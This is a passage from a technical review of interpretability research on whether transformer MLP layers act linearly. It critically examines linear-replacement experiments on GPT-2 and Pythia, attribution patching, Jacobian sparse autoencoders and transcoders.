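The paper's abstract gives 0.06 as the ceiling for "highly nonlinear layers", but layer 11, which has the largest remainder of any layer, exceeds it fourfold. In layer 9, clustering the tokens and fitting each cluster separately did not help, and the best cluster reached only 0.021. A cubic did much better on paragraph breaks in layer 11, where it reached 0.45.

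Balogh interprets the failed fits as evidence that the layers make discrete decisions about each token instead of computing a smooth function. The fits don't establish this. GPT-2's units are GELUs, so the layer is a smooth function regardless of the fits. The failures could also come from having too little data. A full cubic in 50 variables has 23,426 coefficients for each output, but a tenth of the 100,000 tokens leaves only about 7,000 for fitting. With so few tokens, a fit must omit most products of variables or rely heavily on regularization, and it can score badly even when the true function is simple.

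### Replacing a layer with its linear fit

The part of an MLP layer's output that a linear fit misses affects the model's output only if later computation uses it. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026), Balogh's companion paper, therefore replaced one MLP layer at a time with a linear fit, using 10,000 tokens for each fit, and measured the rise in perplexity.

| Model | Layers tested | Smallest rise | Largest rise |
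|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 23 of 24 | 1.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 of 36 | 0.4% | 3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 5 of 12 | 8.6% | 117.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 6 of 24 | 3.1% | 28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | 6 of 16 | 7.4% | 31.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 of 32 | 1.9% | 513.2% |

The figures for GPT-2 Medium leave out its first layer, where Balogh describes linear replacement as catastrophic. In Pythia-2.8B, replacing the first layer also degrades performance the most, by 513 percent, while replacing any one of layers 7 to 15 degrades it by less than 4 percent. GPT-2 Large has no layer where replacement does this much damage. Balogh suggests that the two families differ because Pythia computes attention and MLP in parallel and encodes token positions differently, but he did not test this.

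Replacing a layer with a linear map may barely hurt performance because the layer is close to linear, or because it contributes so little to the residual stream that any rough substitute would do, a possibility Balogh raises. Comparing the linear replacement with deleting the layer would help to separate these explanations, but he acknowledges that he made no comparison with pruning. A large drop in performance is also ambiguous. Each MLP layer in Pythia-2.8B has 2,560 inputs, so 10,000 tokens give fewer than four examples per input dimension, and a poorly estimated W could account for part of the drop.

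The effect also varied widely between tokens, which the averages don't show. In layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the linear replacement raised the loss by 0.003 on the median token and by 0.45 at the 95th percentile. An increase of 0.45 means the model gave the correct next token about 36 percent less probability. The fixed map made little difference to the prediction for most tokens, but it was a poor substitute for a few.

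If we knew in advance which tokens these are, we could flag slopes that may be unreliable. Balogh first thought that function words such as "the" needed the nonlinearity, but the pattern did not hold on new text. He listed 221 tokens that did worse with the linear replacement in one set of Wikipedia articles. Of the 149 that appeared in other Wikipedia articles, 47 still met the criterion for the list and 40 did slightly better with the linear map. How much the replacement hurt a token in one set of articles was almost uncorrelated with how much it hurt that token in the other (r = 0.04).

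Activation vectors were only slightly more useful than words for predicting which tokens needed the full MLP. Sorting the vectors at three depths into 20 clusters each produced no cluster that was consistently linear or consistently nonlinear. A classifier given the whole vector ranked a token that needed the full MLP above one that did not in 54 to 61 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. These tests measure loss, which can stay the same when the layer's output changes, so they do not directly locate the inputs where the Jacobian differs. They suggest, however, that neither the current word nor the rough position of the activation vector identifies the inputs where a fixed linear map fails.

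The companion paper also makes a stronger claim, that the nonlinearity in some middle layers of GPT-2 Medium was "actively harmful". Replacing four of these layers with linear maps initially raised perplexity by 17.9 percent. Further training on Wikipedia text brought perplexity to 10.2 percent below the original model's, and more training brought it to 13.5 percent below. But the same kind of training improved the unmodified model by 14.8 percent, which suggests that most of the gain came from the extra training. Only a version that could mix the linear map and the original MLP did better than this control, improving by 17.3 percent. On LAMBADA, a test set of fiction, the model with four linear layers got 38.6 percent worse.

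### Removing the last MLP layer of GPT-2 small

Balogh's account of discrete decisions is based mainly on layer 11 of GPT-2 small. He looked for units whose activity differed most between tokens with small remainders and tokens with large ones. Seven of the units he found are on for most tokens and tend to be off when the remainder is large. An eighth, unit 2123, does the opposite, and was on for 94.7 percent of the tokens where all seven were off and 0.5 percent of the tokens where all seven were on.

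He then set the whole layer's output to zero and compared perplexity for tokens with different numbers of the seven units on.

| How many of the seven units are on | Tokens | Perplexity with the MLP | Perplexity without it | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11,351 | 5.4 | 7.7 | 43.3% |
| All seven | 129,358 | 39.5 | 43.5 | 10.1% |
| Any number | 499,224 | 32.3 | 37.7 | 16.9% |

Between the extremes, the rise fell steadily with each additional unit that was on. The layer clearly matters more for some tokens than for others, and the activation pattern shows which. But the gap between 43.3 and 10.1 percent does not show that the local map differs between the two groups, because removing a perfectly linear layer could have just as large an effect. The layer's output was also 2.8 times as long when none of the seven units was on, so zeroing it took more away. Testing whether the map differs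 would require replacing the layer in each group with a linear map fitted to the other group's tokens.

Removing the layer raised the loss per token more in the smaller group, but it raised total loss about three times as much on the tokens with all seven units on, because that group has eleven times as many tokens.

Balogh argues that the layer contributes only noise to these tokens and that the model could skip it, because the layer lowers the average probability of the correct next token there. But removing the layer raises perplexity by 10.1 percent, which means that it helps the model predict these tokens. The two measures can give opposite results because perplexity depends on the logarithm of the probability, so it rises sharply when the correct token has a very low probability. Suppose the correct tokens at two positions have probabilities 0.9 and 0.001, and the layer changes them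 to 0.8 and 0.01. The average probability falls from 0.45 to 0.41, but the perplexity over the two positions improves from about 33 to 11.

A unit's switch can accompany a large change without causing it. For example, the state of unit 2123 tracks which group a token belongs to, yet setting its output to zero changed perplexity by less than 0.1 percent. The difference between the groups comes from many units changing together. When a unit switches between two inputs, we can compute its own contribution to the change in the Jacobian exactly, but the switch may also be a sign that hundreds of other units have changed.

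It is hard to judge how special these eight units are. Balogh compared them with 1,000 random sets of eight units with roughly similar firing rates, and no random set showed as strong a relation. But he had picked his eight from 3,072 because of how their activity differed between tokens, so a fairer control would run the same search on shuffled data. An untrained GPT-2 did not show the relation, so training does produce it. He found nothing comparable in GPT-2 Medium and Large, but he checked units with the same index numbers, which are unrelated neurons in a different model, so the check could not have found the structure even if it existed.

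In a third preprint, *Darkness Visible*, published a month later, Balogh (2026) states that the structure appears only in the last layer, whereas the earlier paper found it in six of the twelve layers. The activation of unit 2123 exceeds 1.0 on 11.3 percent of tokens in the later paper and 6.2 percent in the earlier one, although both used about half a million tokens from the same Wikipedia collection.

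These papers show that, in one layer of a small model from 2019, a linear map leaves a large remainder and the layer's importance varies with the token, a variation that its activation pattern tracks. The results on how much a linear replacement degrades a model are better supported because they cover six models, and they show that GPT-2 is unusually easy to approximate. None of the models has a gated MLP. Balogh states that he cannot generalize to SwiGLU layers, and applying the results to current models would require new measurements.

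### Slopes compared with interventions

Attribution patching uses a slope to estimate how much an output would change if researchers replaced some component's activation. If the component's activation is a, its replacement is a′, and g is the gradient of the output with respect to a, then

predicted change = g · (a′ − a)

One backward pass through the model gives the gradient g for every component at once, so thousands of estimates take little more compute than one. Each estimate applies the local map to a finite change. Integrated gradients replaces g with the average gradient along the straight line from a to a′. Its estimate equals the true change, by the path-average identity from the section on ReLU layers, apart from the error of averaging over a limited number of points.

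McCann compared both with measured effects in the small bracket-reading transformer, trained five times from different starting points, and in Pythia-70m, an open language model with six blocks. McCann measured the effects by replacing a component's activation with its average over the data and recording the change in the model's loss.

| Model | Components | Correlation using the starting slope | Correlation using the path average |
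|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket model, five training runs | 10 per run | −0.63 to 0.59 | above 0.9995 |
| Pythia-70m | 6 | 0.05 | 0.98 |

The path-average identity nearly guarantees the 0.98, and the small shortfall comes from using 32 points on each path. McCann acknowledges this and treats the result as a check on the numerical method. The path average also saves no computation here, since it takes 32 gradient computations per component to predict something that could be measured with a single run of the altered model.

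The 0.05 correlation is more informative, but it rests on six points, measured on eight passages of 128 tokens. With six points, a standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.8 to 0.8, so the correlation alone barely constrains how good the slopes are. Stronger evidence is that the slopes predicted effects 10 to 100 times smaller than the measured ones. Such an error would not affect the correlation if it were the same for every component.

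Training largely explains why the predictions are so small. Suppose a component adds a = Wh + b to the residual stream, where h is its internal activation. At a minimum of the training loss, the gradients for W and b are zero, which means that Σ g hᵀ = 0 and Σ g = 0 when summed over all tokens. The slopes then predict that replacing every a with the average ā changes the total loss by

Σ g · (ā − a) = ā · Σ g − Σ g · (Wh + b) = 0

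At a minimum, the prediction over the whole training set is zero, however important the component is. Actual predictions are small and noisy because a real model is never exactly at a minimum and the predictions use only a few passages. McCann similarly explains that near a minimum the gradient is mostly noise and the loss is curved.

A linear estimate of how the loss changes when an activation is replaced can be wrong even with no nonlinear layers, because the loss itself can be curved. Suppose the loss is (a − 1)², where a is a component's activation, currently 1.1. The slope there is 0.2, so the linear estimate for replacing the activation with 0 is 0.2 × −1.1 = −0.22. The true change is +0.99, because the slope averages −0.9 between 1.1 and 0.

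The Pythia result cannot be used to measure MLP switching. The intervention overwrites a block's output, so the slopes inside that block do not affect the prediction. The prediction depends on the later attention layers, normalization steps and MLP layers, the final softmax, and the loss. An MLP unit that changes slope in a later block contributes to the error, but the comparison does not separate its share from the others. Using the training loss as the output also makes this an unusually hard test for predictions based on slopes. Researchers often apply attribution patching to another quantity, such as the difference between the model's scores for two candidate answers, and training does not specifically push the gradient of that difference to zero.

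Path-averaged gradients are properly tested when they predict effects other than the ones they were computed from. McCann computed them in one trained bracket model and used them to predict the effects of the same interventions in other trained copies, after aligning the copies' weights with the first. The correlations between predicted and actual effects fell from almost 1 to between 0.52 and 0.69. A similar test could compare inputs instead of models, by averaging gradients along a path on one text and predicting the effect of an intervention on another.

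To isolate the MLP layer, we have to compare changes at its own output, before later layers and the loss act on it. We would add a known change δ to the layer's input, such as one feature, and compare J(x)δ with the resulting change in the output.

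## What Jacobian sparse autoencoders show about linearity between features

Farnik and colleagues changed one latent at the input of an MLP layer, measured the change in one latent at its output, and compared that change with the Jacobian entry for the pair. The entry matched the change about 98 percent of the time, and most of the curves they traced were straight lines. Because they changed only one latent at a time and kept everything else fixed, these results don't show whether the same slope holds when several latents change together, or in another text.

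### From input latents to output latents

The Jacobian in question belongs to a function that starts from the latents of one SAE and ends at the latents of another:

f_s = e_y ∘ f ∘ d_x ∘ τ_k

Read from right to left, the function has four steps:

1. The TopK rule τ_k acts on the input latents.
2. The decoder d_x of the input SAE turns these latents into an approximation of the MLP's input vector.
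3. The MLP f processes that vector.
4. The encoder e_y of the output SAE turns the result into output latents and applies its own TopK rule.

Step 1 looks redundant, because the input SAE has already set all but k latents to zero. It changes no values, but it does change the derivative. Without it, a latent that is off could still have a nonzero slope, since adding a little of its direction would alter the MLP's output. With it, that slope is zero. All nonzero entries then lie in a block with one row for each active output latent and one column for each active input latent:

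J_active = (E W₂) D (W₁ V)

The rows of E are the encoder directions of the active output latents, the columns of V are the decoder directions of the active input latents, and D holds the slope of every MLP unit. This is the first section's sum over units, written for all active pairs at once. With k = 32, the block has 1,024 entries for each token.

Using this formula adds little training time. On Pythia-70m, a pair of Jacobian SAEs (JSAEs) took 72 minutes to train, about 9 percent longer than two ordinary SAEs at 33 minutes each.

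The function starts after the normalization step that precedes the MLP. A change to a feature in the residual stream would pass through that step first, and the rescaling would also alter every other latent. Including LayerNorm would make the formula require much more computation, because each LayerNorm output depends on all of the inputs. To cover a whole MLP block, *SCALAR* replaced LayerNorm in a small model with a function that acts on each entry separately.

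### The Jacobian penalty

Farnik and colleagues train both SAEs together on the loss

L = MSE(x, x̂) + MSE(y, ŷ) + (λ/k²) Σᵢⱼ |Jᵢⱼ|

The first two terms are the squared errors in reconstructing the MLP's input x and output y. The third is the average absolute value of the entries in the active block, multiplied by a coefficient λ. With λ = 0, the loss trains two ordinary SAEs. The MLP's weights never change, so the penalty can only influence which directions the two dictionaries contain.

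Penalizing absolute values pushes small entries toward zero as hard as large ones, so training tends to leave a few large entries among many tiny ones. A penalty on squares would mainly shrink the large entries. Training could also cut the penalty tenfold without making the Jacobian sparser, by making the output SAE's latents ten times smaller and its decoder directions ten times longer, which would leave every reconstruction the same. Rescaling each decoder direction to length 1 after every training step prevents this.

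No entry in the active block becomes exactly zero, so Farnik and colleagues counted how many exceeded small thresholds such as 0.01. In layer 15 of Pythia-410m, averaged over 10 million tokens, far fewer entries exceeded these thresholds with JSAEs than with ordinary SAEs. Reconstruction was only slightly worse when λ was around 0.5 for this model or around 1 for Pythia-70m. Larger values of λ made reconstruction worse, almost entirely in the output SAE. JSAEs and ordinary SAEs scored similarly on an automated test of how well a language model could describe their latents.

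They also published text examples for five pairs with some of the largest average entries in this layer. In each pair, the input latent and the output latent respond to much the same text:

- the first part of negative contractions, such as "didn" and "couldn"
- the word "there" and verbs such as "may" and "would" that follow it
- fragments of German names
- the prefix "non-"
- food service

These connections look more like one concept carried through the layer than like several concepts combined into a new one. Farnik and colleagues consider such pairs subtle to interpret and leave that to later work.

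### The control with random weights

Farnik and colleagues tested whether SAE training would produce sparse Jacobians on any network by training both kinds of SAE on a version of the model with random weights. With either kind, the Jacobians were sparser in the trained model than in the random one, and the penalty increased sparsity more in the trained model. They concluded that sparse connections partly reflect what the model has learned.

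A commenter on *[PAPER] Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, the LessWrong post announcing the paper, objected that the number of Jacobian entries above a threshold depends on scale. If training only multiplied the MLP's output by a small constant, every entry would shrink by the same factor and fewer would exceed the threshold, although the layer would otherwise compute the same thing. The commenter suggested a measure that ignores overall scale, such as the sum of absolute entries divided by the square root of the sum of squared entries. That measure could still change if the activations were stretched along one feature's direction, because only the entries for that feature would grow.

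The author agreed with much of this, suggested dividing the entries by a norm dominated by the largest of them, and said that the comparison with random weights was not a central claim. The paper addresses scale when it compares JSAEs with ordinary SAEs. In layer 4 of Pythia-70m, the penalty lowered norms that depend on all entries but hardly changed norms that depend on the largest ones, as we would expect if most entries shrank and a few stayed large. The paper has no such check for trained against random weights, so the objection still applies to that comparison.

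### Tests of linearity

To test whether the slopes also hold for large changes, Farnik and colleagues traced one-latent slices, starting from latent values observed on real text in which both latents of each pair were on.

The slices fall into three groups. A linear slice is a straight line. A JumpReLU slice is zero up to a threshold, where it jumps to a straight line. The remaining slices fit neither description.

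A separate test subtracted 1 from the input latent and compared the size of the resulting change in the output latent with the size of the Jacobian entry. The median value of an active input latent was 2.5, so subtracting 1 reduces a typical active latent by 40 percent.

| Test | Model and layer | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of the slice | probably Pythia-410m, layer 15 | 10,000 slices | 88% linear, 10% JumpReLU, 2% neither |
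| Subtract 1 | Pythia-410m, layer 15 | 10 million pairs | 97.7% as predicted |
| Subtract 1 | Pythia-70m, layer 3 | 10,000 pairs | 97.5% as predicted |

It is unclear which model the first row describes, because the passage with these percentages doesn't name one. The paper's main chart of slice shapes is for layer 15 of Pythia-410m, but several charts near the passage are for layer 3 of Pythia-70m. Farnik and colleagues also classified slices in other layers of three Pythia models and report the same qualitative results throughout.

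Each slice ran from 0 to 5, or to 1 above the latent's observed value if that was higher. This range includes 0, so if a slice is straight, the Jacobian also predicts the effect of removing the latent. The range does not cover interventions that raise a latent far above its usual values.

The slices that were neither linear nor JumpReLU were mostly close to straight. In twelve chosen at random, the slope generally changed slowly. Most slices of this kind still passed the subtraction test. The second derivative, estimated from steps of 0.005, was effectively zero for the vast majority of all slices.

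### What caused the failures

In layer 3 of Pythia-70m, 2.1 percent of input-output latent pairs formed a distinct cluster in which the Jacobian entry was near zero, but subtracting 1 from the input latent changed the output latent a lot. Another 0.4 percent were scattered outliers. Farnik and colleagues found that most failures were JumpReLU slices whose jump lay just below the input latent's current value, so subtracting 1 moved the input latent past the jump and the output latent fell to zero.

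The paper doesn't say what produces the jumps, but the only step of f_s that can is the TopK rule in the output SAE, which sets a latent to zero as soon as it is no longer among the k largest. The decoder is linear and a GELU layer is smooth, so neither can make the output jump.

Suppose an output latent has the value 0.60, the smallest of the 32 that are on, and the next largest, at 0.55, is off and therefore set to 0. Subtracting 1 from some input latent lowers the first to 0.59 and raises the second to 0.65, so the first turns off and the second turns on. The Jacobian predicted that the first would fall by 0.01, but it falls by 0.60. The second rises from 0 to 0.65, but the test doesn't record this because that latent was off at the start.

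The frequency of failures roughly fits this account. If 10 percent of slices have a jump between 0 and 5, and the jumps are spread evenly, a step of 1 would cross a jump in about 2 percent of cases. Removing a latent of median size would cross one in about 5 percent.

Most of the failures therefore come from the dictionary and are not evidence of curvature in the MLP. They still matter to anyone who uses the Jacobian as a wiring diagram, because a near-zero entry is supposed to mean there is no connection. In Pythia-410m, a failure rate of 2.3 percent is about 24 of the 1,024 active pairs on an average token.

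The high rate of correct predictions is also less informative because many pairs had little change to predict. In layer 15 of Pythia-410m, the Jacobian entry for a typical pair of latents averaged about 0.0007. Subtracting 1 from the input latent should then change the output latent by about 0.0007, so a prediction of no change would be almost as good. If only 10 percent of the sampled pairs changed appreciably, a cluster containing 2.1 percent of all sampled pairs would be about a fifth of them. The paper doesn't give a separate success rate for these pairs, or how close a prediction had to be to count as correct.

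### JSAEs compared with ordinary SAEs

JSAEs had a noticeably higher share of linear slices than ordinary SAEs. The MLP is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the directions the slices follow and the output directions used to read them, though Farnik and colleagues describe it as additional linearity induced in the MLP.

The penalty might raise the share of linear slices without making any real connection more linear. If an input latent has no effect on an output latent, their slice is a horizontal line, which is linear. A dictionary with more near-zero Jacobian entries will probably have more of these flat slices. Comparing the two kinds of SAE only on slices with a substantial slope would show how much of the difference remains.

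In their preprint's abstract, Farnik and colleagues wrote that Jacobians are a reasonable proxy because MLPs are approximately linear in the JSAE basis. They left this sentence out of the abstract of the version published at the ICML conference in July 2025, but the omission alone does not mean that they withdrew the claim.

### A product has straight slices

The function y = a × b from the first section would score perfectly on all these tests, because each of its slices is a straight line whose slope is the value of the other feature. The second derivative along every slice is therefore zero. At a = b = 2.5, for example, the slope along a is 2.5, so subtracting 1 from a lowers y by exactly 2.5.

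| Start (a, b) | End (a, b) | Predicted change in y | Actual change in y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | +1 | +1 |
| (1, 1) | (2, 2) | +2 | +3 |
| (1, 0) | (3, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (3, 2) | +2 | +6 |
| (2.5, 2.5) | (0, 0) | −12.5 | −6.25 |

The slopes are correct only when one of the two features is held fixed. At b = 0, even the complete slice in a is flat, so a would appear to be disconnected from y.

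A feature that acts as a gate multiplies the effect of another feature, as b does here, so slices can be straight even when one feature gates another. In a SwiGLU layer, a latent that affects only the value branches has straight slices by construction.

Plain GELU layers like those in Pythia can also multiply. For small z, GELU(z) + GELU(−z) is close to 0.798z², and a product is a difference of two squares:

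ab = ¼[(a + b)² − (a − b)²]

Four GELU units with inputs a + b, −a − b, a − b and b − a are enough to approximate the product ab when a and b are small. The first two have output weights of +0.313 and the last two have −0.313. At a = b = 0.1, the weighted outputs sum to 0.00993, and the true product is 0.01.

The curvature of each unit cancels along the slices of this small layer but not between them. For a plain MLP layer, before the output SAE applies its TopK rule, the second derivative along the slice for input latent j is

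Σₖ (eᵢ · oₖ) φ″(zₖ) (wₖ · dⱼ)²

and the rate at which the slope for latent j changes when another latent l changes is

Σₖ (eᵢ · oₖ) φ″(zₖ) (wₖ · dⱼ)(wₖ · dₗ)

In the four-unit layer, with a as latent j and b as latent l, the units with positive output weights add positive terms to both sums. The units with negative output weights add negative terms to the sum for the slice, which cancel the positive ones. In the other sum, their terms are also positive because their input weights on a and b have opposite signs, so that sum is about 1. Whether trained layers contain many such arrangements is an empirical question that testing one latent at a time cannot answer.

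A test with two latents could. Run the layer with neither change, with each change alone, and with both, then compute

f(both) − f(only a) − f(only b) + f(neither)

For the move from (1, 1) to (2, 2), this is 4 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 1, which is the part of the change that the two slopes don't account for. The result is zero if the two latents contribute independently. With 32 active input latents, there are 496 pairs to test for each output latent, so testing a random sample would be more practical than testing them all. Farnik and colleagues report no test of this kind.

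### How much an entry varies between contexts

The paper contains some evidence on whether a slope carries over to other texts. Farnik and colleagues collected Jacobian entries over the first 10,000 records of the English part of C4, a collection of web text. For every pair of latents that were active together at least once, they computed the average absolute value of the entry and its standard deviation across contexts, then reported the median of each statistic over all pairs. The last column below divides one median by the other.

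| Model and layer | Times the median pair occurred | Median standard deviation | Median of the average absolute value | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m, layer 3 | 3 | 0.00220 | 0.00867 | 0.25 |
| Pythia-160m, layer 7 | 2 | 0.00112 | 0.00446 | 0.25 |
| Pythia-410m, layer 15 | 6 | 0.000258 | 0.000676 | 0.38 |

A ratio of 0.25 means that an entry typically differs from its average by about 25 percent. Its values in two randomly chosen contexts would differ more, by about 35 percent in the two smaller models and 54 percent in Pythia-410m. In these layers, a slope measured on one text would usually give the right order of magnitude on another, but not a precise value.

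Some entries also change sign between contexts. If each entry kept the same sign in all contexts, its values and their absolute values would have the same standard deviation. In all three models, the median standard deviation is about 20 to 23 percent lower for the absolute values. These medians do not show how many entries change sign.

These ratios are rough, mainly because most pairs are rare. A standard deviation computed from two observations is on average at least 20 percent too low if the values are normally distributed. The few contexts in which a rare pair occurs may also be nearly identical. Dividing the means over all pairs instead of the medians gives somewhat higher ratios of 0.30, 0.29 and 0.46. Both methods count every pair equally, although a small minority of pairs accounts for most occurrences in Pythia-70m, where the mean number of occurrences per pair was 179 and the median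 was 3. The entries for these common pairs may vary more or less than the typical entry.

The statistics also leave out every context where either latent was off. In the product example, y is zero when b is zero, so an output latent for y would probably be off and the pair would not be counted. The data may therefore omit the contexts where a gate is completely closed.

Together with the slices, these numbers suggest that latents interact. If a pair's slice is a straight line, its slope does not depend on the value of the input latent, so any difference in slope between two contexts must come from the rest of the input. The paper also measured the correlation between a Jacobian entry and the value of its input latent on 10,000 tokens in Pythia-70m. The correlation was mostly small, around 0.1, which supports this interpretation.

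In the product example, the slope in a would have a ratio of 0.25 if b typically varied by a quarter of its average. Moderate gating would therefore fit both the straight slices and the variation between contexts. In Pythia, the variation comes from the GELU units, whose slopes depend on all active latents together. The published statistics do not show whether a few identifiable latents control a given connection or whether many small influences add up.

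### Cutting many connections at once

*SCALAR* tests JSAEs by changing many latents at once. It ranks the connections between two SAEs by their average importance over many inputs, using integrated gradients, and keeps only the top n. For each output latent, it zeroes all input latents with no remaining connection to that output latent, runs the layer, and records the resulting value. These values replace the normal output latents, and the score measures how much the model's predictions change as n varies. Lower scores mean fewer connections are needed.

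This test is harder than a slice because a single step can remove most of the active latents. It also uses the same connections for every text, so a connection that matters only in some contexts has to be kept or dropped for all of them.

The test model was tiny, with four layers and 216,000 parameters, and was trained to predict Shakespeare's text character by character. The table shows how much lower the scores were with JSAEs than with ordinary TopK SAEs.

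| Layer | Reduction in score with JSAEs |
|---|---|
| 0 | −602% ± 336% |
| 1 | 24.5% ± 1.6% |
| 2 | 9.6% ± 0.5% |
| 3 | −14.1% ± 1.0% |
| Sum over all layers | 8.5% ± 0.4% |

JSAEs did better in the two middle layers and worse in the first and last. Both kinds of SAE had very small scores in the first layer, so its huge percentage hardly affects the total. *SCALAR* attributes that percentage to a poorly tuned λ. The score also combines the number of connections needed with how well the SAEs reconstruct the activations.

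The overall improvement of 8.5 percent is modest compared with the large drop Farnik and colleagues found in the number of sizeable Jacobian entries. Interactions between latents could explain part of the difference, since the penalty acts on slopes at one input while the benchmark removes many latents at once. But the two results come from very different models, and the benchmark did not measure interactions separately.

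### Gated models

All JSAE results so far come from models with plain MLP layers. Farnik and colleagues expected the method to extend fairly easily to gated layers, and this seems right for computing the Jacobian. The derivative of a gated layer has a gate term and a value term, so the formula for the active block needs one extra matrix multiplication.

It is less clear whether the slices would stay as straight in a gated model. A latent that reaches both branches of a unit gets multiplied by itself, which bends its slice. A commenter on the LessWrong post doubted that JSAEs would find sparse connections in gated models, because there was evidence that transcoders work less well on them. Even straight slices would be weak evidence of linearity, since gated layers are built to multiply latents together.

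A limited search up to October 2026 found no JSAE trained on a gated MLP layer. The closest work on a gated model is *Shaped SAEs* by Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026), who describe JSAEs as unrelated to their method. They average over 1,000 prompts the Jacobian from one layer of Gemma-2-2B to the last layer. They keep the 1,536 of the residual stream's 2,304 directions that this average map amplifies most, and train an SAE on the part of the activations that lies in those directions. Their Jacobian covers many layers and has no entries between latents, so it cannot be used to test whether the connections across a single gated layer are linear.

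*PolySAE* (2026) adds products of latents to an SAE's decoder to model how features interact within one activation vector. A JSAE instead relates the features before an MLP layer to those after it.

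## What transcoders show about linear connections between features

Jacobian SAEs leave the MLP layer as it is, and the slopes between their latents change from one text to another. A transcoder replaces the layer with sparse latents whose connections to later latents have the same weights for every text. The weights are constant by design, so their constancy is evidence about the original model only if the transcoder computes its outputs in the same way as the layer it replaces, which a close match between the outputs doesn't guarantee.

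### Moving the nonlinearity into the latents

Latent j of a transcoder has an encoder direction eⱼ, a bias cⱼ and a decoder direction dⱼ. In the version that Dunefsky and colleagues trained,

zⱼ = ReLU(eⱼ · x + cⱼ)

TC(x) = Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ + b

The transcoder is a ReLU layer, so its Jacobian is the sum of the matrices dⱼeⱼᵀ over the latents that are on. In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue that this nonlinearity is easier to work with than the MLP's because training for sparsity gives the transcoder hidden units that a person can interpret.

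With JSAEs, the MLP sits between an input latent and an output latent, so each connection runs through thousands of units. A transcoder latent reads the MLP's input, applies its own threshold and writes directly to the MLP's output. Researchers trace connections from the decoder of one latent to the encoder of a latent in a later layer. The residual stream only adds vectors, so the direct path between the two latents is linear except for normalization.

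Some transcoders use JumpReLU latents, whose activations jump at a positive threshold, like the JumpReLU slices in the previous section. The connections in these transcoders are still linear wherever no latent crosses its threshold.

### A fixed weight times an activation

Suppose a later latent has encoder direction e′ and bias c′. Its activation is ReLU(e′ · x′ + c′), where x′ is the residual stream at that point. Since x′ is a sum of everything that earlier layers wrote, e′ · x′ is also a sum, with one term per layer. Replacing an earlier MLP with its transcoder turns that MLP's term into

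e′ · TC(x) = Σⱼ zⱼ (dⱼ · e′) + e′ · b

Latent j therefore contributes zⱼ (dⱼ · e′). Its activation zⱼ depends on the text, while the product dⱼ · e′ depends only on trained weights. For two SAE latents with an MLP between them, the corresponding estimate multiplies the first latent's activation by the slope of the second latent with respect to the first, and both factors depend on the text.

As an example of what the fixed weight leaves out, suppose latent A feeds latent B with a weight of 0.5. Let r be the rest of B's input, including its bias, so that B = ReLU(0.5A + r).

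| A | r | Contribution of A | B | Change in B when A is set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | −2 |
| 4 | −1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | −3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The contribution is 2 in every row, but it equals the effect of removing A only in the first, where B stays on. In the second row, B turns off halfway through the change. In the third, B is already off, and A would have to rise above 6 before B turned on. The slope from A to B still depends on the input, but it has only two possible values, 0.5 when B is above its threshold and 0 when B is below it. Dunefsky and colleagues derive their formula by assuming that the receiving latent is on and ignoring its bias.

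Measured contributions can also exceed the activation they explain. In GPT-2 small, Ge and colleagues studied a latent that activates on text inside square brackets. At three positions, a latent for the opening bracket contributed 104.1, 102.6 and 314.2 percent of the first latent's activation, and negative contributions from other inputs offset the excess. If attention stays fixed, removing the 314.2 percent contribution can lower the activation by at most 100 percent, because the activation cannot go below zero.

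Researchers can still use the fixed weights to answer questions that they cannot answer from a single text. One such question, from the first section, is whether a later feature activated by a feature for Polish surnames would also respond to English surnames. Dunefsky and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, where a layer 6 latent had its two strongest connections from layer 0 with a latent for endings such as "kowski" and "chenko" and a latent for English surnames such as Burnett and Hawkins. They also used weights to identify what the layer 0 latents respond to, by taking the dot product of each latent's encoder direction with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary.

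They also used the weights to guess what a latent does without reading any text that activates it. In one of nine such studies, they traced a latent in layer 8 back to latents for semicolons, surnames, years and an opening parenthesis. They guessed that it responds to semicolons inside citations such as "(Vaswani et al. 2017; Elhage et al. 2021)". They then looked at the texts that activated it most, which confirmed the guess. In this study, they combined the weights with activations on a few prompts whose text they could not see. A large weight alone does not show that two latents are ever on for the same text.

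### Effects that pass through other latents

Weights can be multiplied along a chain of latents only while every latent in between stays on. If A feeds B with a weight of 0.5 and B feeds a third latent C with a weight of 2, raising A by 1 raises C's input by 0.5 × 2 = 1 when B is on, but has no effect when B is off. Ge and colleagues likewise distinguish direct effects between active latents, which are linear, from indirect effects, which may not be.

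Indirect effects can be a large part of the total. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an", because the word after it is "accountant". They found latents for the planned word and changed them:

- Setting the latents to zero made "an" less likely on prompts where the model had answered correctly.
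- Multiplying them by five made "an" more likely on prompts where it had failed.
- Repeating both changes with all other latents held fixed, so that only direct connections could act, had much weaker effects. Multiplying then lowered the probability of the correct word about as often as it raised it.

A table of direct weights would therefore have missed much of what these latents do.

### What has to stay fixed

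The formula for a direct connection also depends on quantities outside the transcoders. An attention head moves information from token s to token t by applying a fixed matrix W_OV to the vector at s and multiplying the result by an attention weight α. A latent at s then contributes

zⱼ α (e′ᵀ W_OV dⱼ)

to a later latent at t. The expression in parentheses is fixed, but α depends on the features present at both tokens. Dunefsky and colleagues treat α as a constant, so their contributions include what a head copies but not how features determine where it looks.

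In an example from Ge and colleagues, GPT-2 small is given "Video in WebM support: Your browser doesn't support HTML5 video in Web" and should continue with "M". A latent for the earlier "M" supplies 35 percent of the activation of a latent that promotes capital letters. An attention head attends to that "M" because a latent for the current "Web" matches another latent that marks tokens preceded by "Web". Holding attention constant shows the connection from "M" but omits the match that directs the head to it, which Ge and colleagues recover by tracing the attention score in a separate step.

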